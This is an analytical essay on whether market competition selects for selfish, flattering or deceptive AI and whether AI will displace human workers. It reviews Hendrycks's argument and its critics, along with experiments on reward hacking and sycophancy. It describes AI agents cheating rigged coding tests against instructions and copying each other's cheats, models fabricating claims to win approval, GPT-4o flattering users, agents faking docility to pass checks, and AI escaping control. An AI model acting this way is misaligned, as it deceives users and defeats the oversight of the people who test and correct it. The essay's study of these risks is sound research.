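Leontief put more weight on politics. He wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He thought markets alone would no longer both shorten working hours and raise incomes, as they once had. The average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped falling. He wanted the government to shorten it further and make up the lost income through taxes and benefits, without holding technology back. The Horse Association of America lobbied on behalf of horses and blamed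 tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but it did not stop the decline. Unlike horses, voters could act on their own behalf, provided that governments still have to listen to them.

### New kinds of work

Tractors replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for farm labour by about 1.7 million workers, equal to 24% of all farm employment that year. White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955 without the tractor. Many former farm workers were able to learn other trades, and they moved to the cities and found jobs in factories and services. Few horses could be moved to other work, because engines were replacing them almost everywhere at once.

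Many of the jobs that people found were new. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economists David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. They also matched patents to occupations and found that new titles appeared faster where inventions extended what workers could do, and more slowly where inventions automated existing tasks.

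The new jobs of the last eighty years are strong evidence against the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work to go round. They are weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly everything, because no machine could do most of those jobs when people took them. Railways also created new work for horses, at the stations, and motor vehicles later took it away. Whether new work will keep going to people depends on how quickly machines can learn to do it.

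### The evidence on AI so far

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures some of this directly. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the start, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

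That is a very fast rise, and it is relevant to whether production needs people. But the index covers only work that people can do remotely at a computer, so it doesn't show whether machines could mine, build and repair without us. It also doesn't measure how many freelancers lose work. An agent that matches a professional on 41% of projects still falls short on most of them, and a client may need a person to identify those projects. Similarly, the tractor of 1920 was excellent at ploughing, but most of its owners still needed horses for other jobs. Improvements to the tractor removed that need within about twenty years.

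Employment figures are harder to interpret. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI only as a possible cause. The fall began more than two years before the Remote Labor Index appeared, when the best agent could still complete only one freelance project in forty, which is a reason for caution about attributing the fall to AI. AI could still have reduced hiring earlier by helping each office worker do more.

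According to the report, the jobs are missing because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off. Horse numbers fell in much the same way, as people bred fewer of them. If AI turns out to be the cause, layoff figures will understate its effect, just as slaughterhouse figures understated the effect of the tractor. But unlike horses that were never bred, the people whom offices didn't hire exist and need an income. Many of them may have found other work, since there are 4.4 million more jobs elsewhere in the economy.

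## AI products in a competitive market: the argument that selection favours AI over humans

Tractors displaced horses because they did the same work more cheaply, but with AI, the character of the machine may matter as well as its cost. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will replace people with AI systems and will also make those systems selfish, whatever their developers intend.

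### From varied agents to selfish ones

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI agents, programs that act on their own to reach a goal. He expects agents to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. His version of heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that new agents resemble earlier ones. Developers usually start from an existing system, and even those who train a model from scratch reuse older designs and data. Fitness differs because people adopt and imitate some agents more than others.

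He compares this to the history of web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as more websites stopped working in it. Its replacement, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Some traits that help an agent spread are ones its users would not choose. Accurate and cheap agents do well, but so do agents that only seem useful, for instance because they tell people what they want to hear. If a company would have to rebuild its daily operations to switch an agent off, that agent will probably outlast one that is easy to remove. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, which gives others a reason to adopt it.

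So far this shows only that some kind of selection will occur. Hendrycks also has to show that it will outweigh what developers want, and here he relies on competition. A company that takes its time over safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. In his military example, a government may well hand its weapons over to AI despite seeing a 10% chance of losing control of them, because it thinks refusing means certain defeat.

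His historical evidence is weaker. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Later programs such as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against themselves, and language models picked up abilities that their makers had not foreseen, including the ability to explain how to make bombs. Developers gave up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance, but they might have done so without any rivals, because learned systems can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand. And a system that is harder to understand isn't necessarily more selfish.

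In the paper's best-known example, one company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less scrupulous company tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents behave alike most of the time, because most work can be done legally. Occasionally, though, breaking the law would help and nobody would notice, and only the second agent is free to do it. Because the second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, Hendrycks expects it to do better in general, which would lead other companies to copy it.

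That conclusion depends on how well the second agent judges its chances. If it gains £1,000 from each of nine undetected offences and then pays a £10,000 fine for the tenth, it would have done better to obey. The conclusion also depends on whether anyone rewards good conduct. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a line of identical agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. In their example, doing the task succeeds in 80% of rounds and following the rule succeeds in the other 20%, and only agents that succeed leave copies. A line that always chooses the task grows fastest until the first round in which following the rule succeeds, and then it dies out. In the long run, the fastest-growing line has 80% of its agents do the task and 20% follow the rule, although each agent then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

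Real markets are less harsh than this model, since a company seldom loses every copy of a product at once. But the model suggests a more careful version of Hendrycks's claim, in which selection produces about as much good conduct as the environment rewards. It produces none where good conduct is never rewarded, as in a test that scores only finished tasks.

Hendrycks's remaining premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear, though no lion intends to harm lions in general. Hendrycks uses "selfish" so broadly that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person.

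### Why human kindness may not carry over

Natural selection also produced people, who often help strangers. Hendrycks therefore considers whether each of the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would protect us from AI.

In reciprocity, people help those who may return the favour or tell others that they are helpful. This works only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks points out that we rarely cooperate with ravens, and thinks that very capable AI would gain as little from cooperating with us.

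In 1863, Samuel Butler hoped that machines would be kind to us because they would need us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this hope into a mathematical model. In the model, all the AI systems in a line sometimes fail at once because they share software and computers, and people help to restart them. A line that spends effort on helping people grows more slowly in normal times, but selection can still favour helpfulness as insurance against these failures if people restart the helpful lines first.

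Helpful systems lose their advantage if people can't tell which systems helped them, or if the systems become good enough at restarting themselves. A thriving human population is good for AI in general, but this doesn't favour helpful systems over unhelpful ones, which benefit just as much. Butler's hope therefore also depends on people rewarding the machines that help them.

Another mechanism is kinship. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads if

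relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. A person and an AI have a relatedness of zero, so no gain to one is large enough for selection to favour help from the other. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. AI systems that share code, however, would be close relatives of one another. Hendrycks adds that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not like to be in the cows' position.

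Group selection gives little more reason to expect AI systems to cooperate with people. A group whose members help one another can beat a group of loners, but a mixed group of people and AI systems would beat a group of AI systems alone only if the people contributed something. Groups whose members are friendly to one another can also be brutal to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

Hendrycks argues that anyone who expects clever machines to work out that they ought to treat us well is assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that an AI that knew them would act on them. An AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might decide that people take up too much space and energy. One that followed Kant's ethics would not kill us or lie to us, but it might not care whether our lives went well.

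These arguments make it doubtful that AI would evolve kindness towards us on its own. They apply less to kindness that developers build in on purpose. Dogs are not our relatives either, but they are friendly to us because breeders selected for friendliness.

### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks thinks people can still prevent this outcome. He proposes using several safeguards at once, hoping that each will cover gaps in the others.

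Rewards used in training can backfire, as in his story of a Paris dog that got a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine and then began pushing children in. Because people disagree about values, he suggests that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote on what the AI should do.

An agent might also behave well only while someone is testing it. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars had software that cut their emissions during official tests. Hendrycks therefore wants checks on what happens inside the agent. These include an "artificial conscience" (a separate module that blocks immoral actions) and tools that inspect an agent's workings for signs of deception.

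As a safeguard outside the individual agent, he suggests that AI systems with different goals could band together against any one of them that tries to seize power. He wants regulators to approve AI systems before they are used, as they do with aircraft. He also advises against building AI systems that can suffer, and against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit what people could do about dangerous ones. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. By his own reasoning this last proposal matters most, because he expects competition to weaken all the others.

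### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think very little follows from this. In their view, Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He argues that selection will act on AI because AI development meets the three minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, but his evidence that selection will produce selfishness comes from lions and liver flukes, which are products of blind selection.

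Hendrycks partly anticipated this. In an appendix, he explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because developers can't choose freely. A company that picks the most competitive agent because it fears its rivals is doing what competition forces it to do, and on that view nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a choice made under pressure still counts as directing the process.

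To compare AI with clearer cases, Boudry and Friederich use what Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces. The idea is to imagine a graph with an axis for each feature that makes a process more or less Darwinian. Textbook cases of natural selection sit together in one corner, and other processes lie nearer or farther away. Most computer viruses are some distance off, because they spread and compete but don't mutate. Empires are too, because they grow and swallow their neighbours without having anything like offspring. AI development differs from the textbook cases in several ways:

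| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors | Mostly developers' decisions |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a large redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Also from rival products, especially open-source ones |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, buyers and regulators |

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) likewise assumes that the descendants of AI systems will be designed rather than produced by random mutation, and that people will at first decide which lineages get computing power.

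Boudry and Friederich regard the last row, the choice of what to keep, as by far the most important. They are probably right, because that choice could make AI turn out more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. Tangled inheritance makes lines of descent harder to trace, but a harmful feature can pass from one company's product to another's as easily as a useful one. Large, deliberate changes can also be dangerous.

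### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed in the wild. House cats, by contrast, are only half domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

Domestication can happen under fierce competition. If a breeder lets only the gentlest few dogs in each litter have puppies, a fiercer contest produces gentler dogs. Similarly, companies fighting over customers may compete to offer the most obliging product. Boudry and Friederich think most of the pressure on chatbots already favours obliging ones. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker rushes to correct it. Even hostile governments, which might want robots that kill, would not want robots that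 turn on their owners.

Boudry concedes that domestication tames animals only partly. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse, because breeders had to start with wild animals that already wanted to stay alive. AI doesn't descend from wild animals, which ought to make it easier to tame, although language models learn from text written by people, who do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich but draws a different warning from their view. If people select AI for pleasing them, the likely result is a flatterer that gives users what they want even when it is bad for them. Hendrycks also lists flattery among the traits that will spread, though he calls it selfish and his critics call it submissive.

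A clever agent might understand what people are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would do this only if it were selfish already, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks is supposed to prove. They add that natural selection could have produced this selfishness only if it had built up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

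This answer is incomplete, because imperfect tests can favour fakes even if no agent plans to deceive anyone. Lo and Zhao show how in another part of their model, where people penalise agents they judge to be self-serving by letting them leave fewer copies, but misjudge one agent in ten. An honest agent gives up 10% of its growth to help people, while a fake gives up 15% to look helpful and always passes the test. Plainly self-serving agents give up nothing, and a fourth type gives up 20% to copy itself where people can't penalise it.

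If the penalty takes away 10% of an agent's copies, it barely hurts the plainly self-serving agents, and they grow fastest. At 30% the honest agents win, with a growth factor of 0.873 against 0.850 for the fakes. At 90% the fakes win, because honest agents that fail the test by mistake lose so many copies that the average for honest agents falls to 0.819. If better tests meant that people misjudged only one agent in twenty, honest agents would stay just ahead of the fakes even under the harshest possible penalty, by 0.855 to 0.850. The model doesn't explain where the fakes come from, since Lo and Zhao put them in at the start, while in Volkswagen's case engineers supplied them.

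Boudry and Friederich leave aside a separate argument, called instrumental convergence, that a capable AI would protect itself even without a history of selection, because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power, selection could make them dominant and hard to switch off, and superintelligent ones would be a grave danger. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army trying to breed the perfect soldier by fencing off a huge jungle, filling it with robots, and letting the winners of each battle use a factory to make more of themselves. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody will try this, or that AI will escape control by accident. They also note that a very intelligent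 AI that controlled its own reproduction would probably design its descendants instead of leaving them to blind selection, though people would have no say in that process either.

The collaboration made Friederich slightly less worried about evolution as a source of selfish AI, although he still worries about other dangers. It also led Boudry to take evolutionary dangers slightly more seriously. Boudry defended their general view again in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and biologists who expect AI to copy itself have since objected to it.

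### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Hendrycks's critics can cite two industries that became safer while competition was fierce. In aviation, passengers care about crashes more than almost anything else, and an airline that neglects safety can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it.

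Some early critics of nuclear power expected competing operators to cut corners until reactors became dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear power has instead become one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. Some analysts now think the safety rules have become excessive.

These cases refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition made it safer. Both industries have strict regulators, and Hendrycks uses aviation to argue for regulation. He credits the American system of approving aircraft in advance with a 95% fall in deaths over about twenty years. It is hard to see how customers could have selected for safer nuclear reactors, since a household can't tell which reactor its electricity came from. Boudry himself attributes much of the improvement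 in nuclear safety to public fear of radiation, which led to tougher rules.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons why AI might be harder to make safe. One is its range of uses. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor might overheat and guard against each, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers and regulators will test AI for many different uses, so many separate pressures will act against bad behaviour. That may be so, but each test catches only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

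The other reason is that developers don't fully understand how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders directed heredity for thousands of years without understanding it. But their own example shows the limits of this answer, because attempts to breed better potatoes often produced poisonous ones, and breeders who can't see the poison can't select against it until somebody gets ill.

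### Does a market choose like a breeder?

A breeder who wants gentle dogs can see which ones bite, minds when they do, and decides which ones have puppies. Buyers in a market can do the same for some traits. A rude chatbot annoys the person who pays for it, who can switch to another. But buyers may not notice a harmful trait, or may not mind it if somebody else suffers the harm.

Hendrycks's law-breaking agent is a case where the buyer doesn't mind, because its offences profit its owner and harm other people. Market selection could easily favour such an agent, but it would be like a fighting dog, domesticated and loyal to its owner. So Hendrycks can be right that competition will spread harmful agents, and Boudry and Friederich can also be right that these agents won't try to dominate everyone, including their owners, though the difference may not matter much to the victims.

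Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens to a trait that the market doesn't reward. They gave twenty AI agents multiplication problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Every agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charged nothing for wrong answers but one unit for each token an agent wrote (roughly a short word or part of one). When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions.

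After 25 rounds, the agents' accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so the second market, which selected for short answers, also selected for wrong ones. One instruction that evolved there began "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have been scheming, because nobody had told them how they earned money or whether their answers were right.

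In a third version, the experimenters replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. Rewording alone may therefore improve accuracy a little, which would explain part of the rise in the first market but makes the collapse in the second more striking. A real customer would notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies to work that nobody checks. There, the market produced a cheap and useless product rather than a loyal or dangerous one.

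### A safer product against a cheaper one

A shop may prefer the more harmful of two AI agents if its customers bear the harm. Suppose two agents handle customer records equally well, but the safer one costs the shop £100 a month and the cheaper one £90. Each sometimes leaks a customer's details, which costs that customer £1,000. The chance of a leak in any month is 0.5% with the safer agent and 3% with the cheaper one, so the average monthly harm is £5 and £30 respectively. Including that harm, the safer agent costs £105 a month and the cheaper one £120. The safer agent is therefore better for the shop and its customers taken together, but the shop saves £10 a month with the cheaper one because it doesn't pay for the leaks.

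Now suppose the law makes the maker compensate the victims, and the maker adds the expected cost to its price. Or suppose leaks become public and the shop loses business.

| What happens after a leak | Monthly cost to the shop: safer agent | Monthly cost to the shop: cheaper agent | Which spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer bears the loss | £100 | £90 | Cheaper |
| The maker pays in one case in four | £101.25 | £97.50 | Cheaper |
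| The maker always pays | £105 | £120 | Safer |
| Three leaks in four become public, and each costs the shop £800 in lost business | £103 | £108 | Safer |

Shops start to select against leaks, as a breeder who disliked them would, when an average leak costs the maker or the shop £400, which is 40% of the harm. Below that level, their choices take no more account of customers' losses than natural selection would, even though each shop chooses carefully.

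How fast this happens depends on how readily shops switch. Suppose each £5 of advantage multiplies the ratio of the favoured agent's users to the other's by 1.3 every year. If the two start level and nobody pays for leaks, the cheaper agent has 93% of the market after five years. If the law then makes the maker pay for leaks in full, the safer agent has 79% after another five years, even though neither agent has changed and no shop has become more ethical.

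Publicity works as a remedy only if shops can learn which agent caused which leak, as passengers can learn which airline crashed. If makers are liable, shops need less information because the price reflects the danger, but a court still has to trace the harm to the product.

Both remedies, liability and publicity, work badly for disasters. Suppose the cheaper agent does the same £30 of harm on average, but as one £30 million disaster in every million months of use. If its maker owns only £5 million, it can pay a sixth of the damage, so it needs to add £5 to its price instead of £30. A safer agent with a sixth of the risk, from a maker of the same size, would add 83p. Shops would then pay £95 for the dangerous agent and £100.83 for the safer one, and the dangerous one would spread even if the courts worked perfectly. Publicity would come too late, because there would be no accident record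 before the first disaster. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could make prices reflect the full harm again if insurers could estimate the risk. Otherwise a regulator would have to inspect the products before anyone used them, which is what Hendrycks wants. He says people wrote the rules of aviation "in blood", after crashes, and he doesn't think we can safely learn about AI that way.

Liability and publicity can change which AI agent a shop buys, but they give it no reason to keep employing a clerk. If a clerk costs £2,000 a month and either agent can do the whole job, the shop saves at least £1,880 in every row of the table. A lost job is not an accident for which anyone has to pay compensation, and the shop isn't indifferent to it, since it buys the agent to make that saving. Boudry and Friederich's reply works well against the fear that markets will breed AI with a lust for power.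 But it hardly affects step 3 of the argument for displacement, that those who do without people compete better, because a perfectly domesticated agent would serve such competitors best.

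## What competition has selected for in released AI models

Hendrycks and his critics argue mostly from examples of animals, aircraft and hypothetical markets. But records of real AI models also show what people kept and changed when they built new models from old ones.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where companies and hobbyists publish AI models for others to download and alter. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered the site's records on 1.86 million models. People who upload an altered model can name the one they started from, and the researchers used these entries to link models to their parents. Uploaders had fine-tuned the parent (trained it further on new data), compressed it, attached a small add-on or merged it with another model.

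Fitness differs from one model to the next. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. Some lines elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

The researchers measured heredity by comparing the text of the models' records, which list details such as licence, languages and task. Two records score 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none, with rare terms counting for more. Fine-tuned models from the same family had much more similar records than models paired at random. That meets Godfrey-Smith's minimal requirement for heredity. But the comparison left out the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it reveals little about how the models behave.

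Oddly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose a model has ten traits and each of its children differs from it in one random trait. Each child then matches its parent on nine traits, but two children will usually match each other on only eight. If the same three traits instead change in the same way in both children, each matches the parent on seven and they match each other on all ten. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people alter models often and in consistent directions. Some of the likeness may come from how models are recorded, since siblings' records can carry a tag naming the same parent, but the individual traits also changed in consistent directions.

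Laufer and colleagues found that licences changed in 15% of the cases where they could compare parent and offspring. They could rank the twenty most common licences so that 84% of the changes went in the same direction, compared with about half if changes were random. Models tended to move from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licence of the Gemma models, for example, bans some uses and requires anyone who passes a model on to pass on the terms as well. When offspring switched to another licence, they most often took one with no such rules. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers want openness more than they fear lawsuits, though some uploaders may not have read the licence.

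A licence is one of the few ways a company can control what others do with a model it has published, but it is unreliable because models derived from it may be released under a different licence. If 15% of derived models changed licence in each generation, only about 44% of lines of descent would keep the original licence through five generations.

Offspring also supported fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and around 30% of altered models had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A model's task changed in 23% of cases, usually from basic processing of text or speech towards uses such as classification.

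The study mostly measured differences between parent models and their offspring, which count as redesign, not selection, in the Price equation that Nettle uses. Showing selection for English would require evidence that English-only models have more offspring than others, which Laufer and colleagues didn't test. They suggest that a market for English products caused the drift toward English, which is plausible. Still, the data are stronger evidence that people redesign models in similar ways than that some models outcompete others.

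### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models are trained only to win customers, voters or readers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which generally worked better, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

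They tested each trained model against its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. Another AI model, GPT-4o, looked for misleading claims in the sales pitches and disinformation in the rest. The results for the second training method were:

| Contest and model | Audience choosing the trained model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
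| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model still advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that, after training, both models used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts.

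The percentage increases in the paper's abstract sound more alarming than the rates in its table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is a change from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, and its pitches hardly became more popular. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception.

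A simulated audience can show that training on approval may produce falsehoods nobody asked for. It can also predict some human choices. When El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, those people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

But that check covered only how appealing the descriptions were. A simulated customer never receives the case, so it can't discover that it isn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented facts. The results also depended on how the simulated people were described. When they had only an age, sex, income and similar details instead of a life story, misleading pitches and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't, and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

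So the experiment supports a limited version of Hendrycks's fear, that competition favours deception where the people choosing can't check the claims. El and Zou rewarded popularity and got falsehoods as well, which also supports step 2 of the argument for displacement, that competitive success, rather than anyone's aim for the whole, decides what spreads.

### GPT-4o and the trouble with being liked

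Something similar had happened in a real product a few months earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose which version to release. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these out on some users. The users preferred a version known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

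The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought an update called HH flattered users too much and tried too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April because the user figures were good. Users soon complained that it praised everything, including a proposal for a café serving soggy cereal. The company began withdrawing it three days after its release.

OpenAI trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users then chose it over other versions, so their approval shaped it twice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training on these ratings, along with other changes, probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had no specific test for flattery before release. It promised to add one and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user figures looked good.

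The withdrawal didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered it too flattering as well. Biologists call this pattern hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and HH itself was in use for only a few days. But they are a good reason to treat excessive agreement as a harmful trait, not just an irritating one.

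In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and was more willing to challenge delusions. Many users hated the change, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of a sample of 1,482 posts, and signs of practical dependence, for instance at work, in about 13%.

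GPT-4o lasted another six months partly because people had grown fond of it. Hendrycks had predicted that products that are hard to remove would last longer, though he was thinking of business operations rather than affection. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards such attachment as a safety problem in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

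OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this may still have been about 100,000 people. Some of them tried to build replacements at home. Newer models already had part of what these users liked. OpenAI (2026) says that their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose how warm the chatbot should be.

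Both sides of the dispute over domestication can cite this episode. Users' approval favoured a harmful trait that OpenAI had already listed as one to avoid. But the company then selected against the trait, much as Boudry and Friederich would expect, and could do so because it controlled the copies. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, one supporter proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights. If OpenAI did so, it could no longer withdraw the model.

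The pressure also returned. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't judge success by how long people spend in ChatGPT but does track whether they return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company that has to please the same users every day may find it hard to keep selecting against traits they like.

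### Cheating that spreads between agents

Users and developers chose between versions of GPT-4o, but AI agents that work together can also copy each other's behaviour directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this copying with about 20,000 agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem whose test had one wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' previous code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

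Agents were less honest in some other conditions than the second figure suggests. A single sentence explaining that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. In a later experiment that included this sentence, one accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17% to 58% for a related model.

Vaid then looked at why agents copied cheats. A cheat in the file showed them both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. Permission mattered, since the share of agents who copied fell from 96% to 68% when the file also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. But permission can't fully explain the copying, because many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

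Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code the check had accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated grew from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. Some of that gap may be due to problems that made whole neighbourhoods more likely to cheat, since Vaid controlled only where the first cheater was placed. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents cheated after the same number of rounds.

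This is horizontal transmission, like the spread of the Micronesian canoe rig, and every agent kept the same weights. The cheating was also poorly inherited. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, barely above the comparison rate of 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

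Cheating would build up over generations only if something preserved it, such as a shared memory or the data used to train the next model. Vaid leaves open whether that would happen. Honest agents also had no way to succeed in the experiments, because every correct program failed the test. As in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model, agents behaved about as well as their surroundings rewarded them for doing. The one exception was Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, which never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

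### When competition helps

The exception shows that a model can resist this kind of contagion, though models differ a great deal in how well they do. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats, its successor Opus 5 did so much less often, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. Companies that buy coding agents want programs that work, so they have a reason to prefer agents that don't cheat. If that preference caused the differences, competition would have improved the models' behaviour, but neither study shows that it did. Anthropic might have made the same changes without any rivals.

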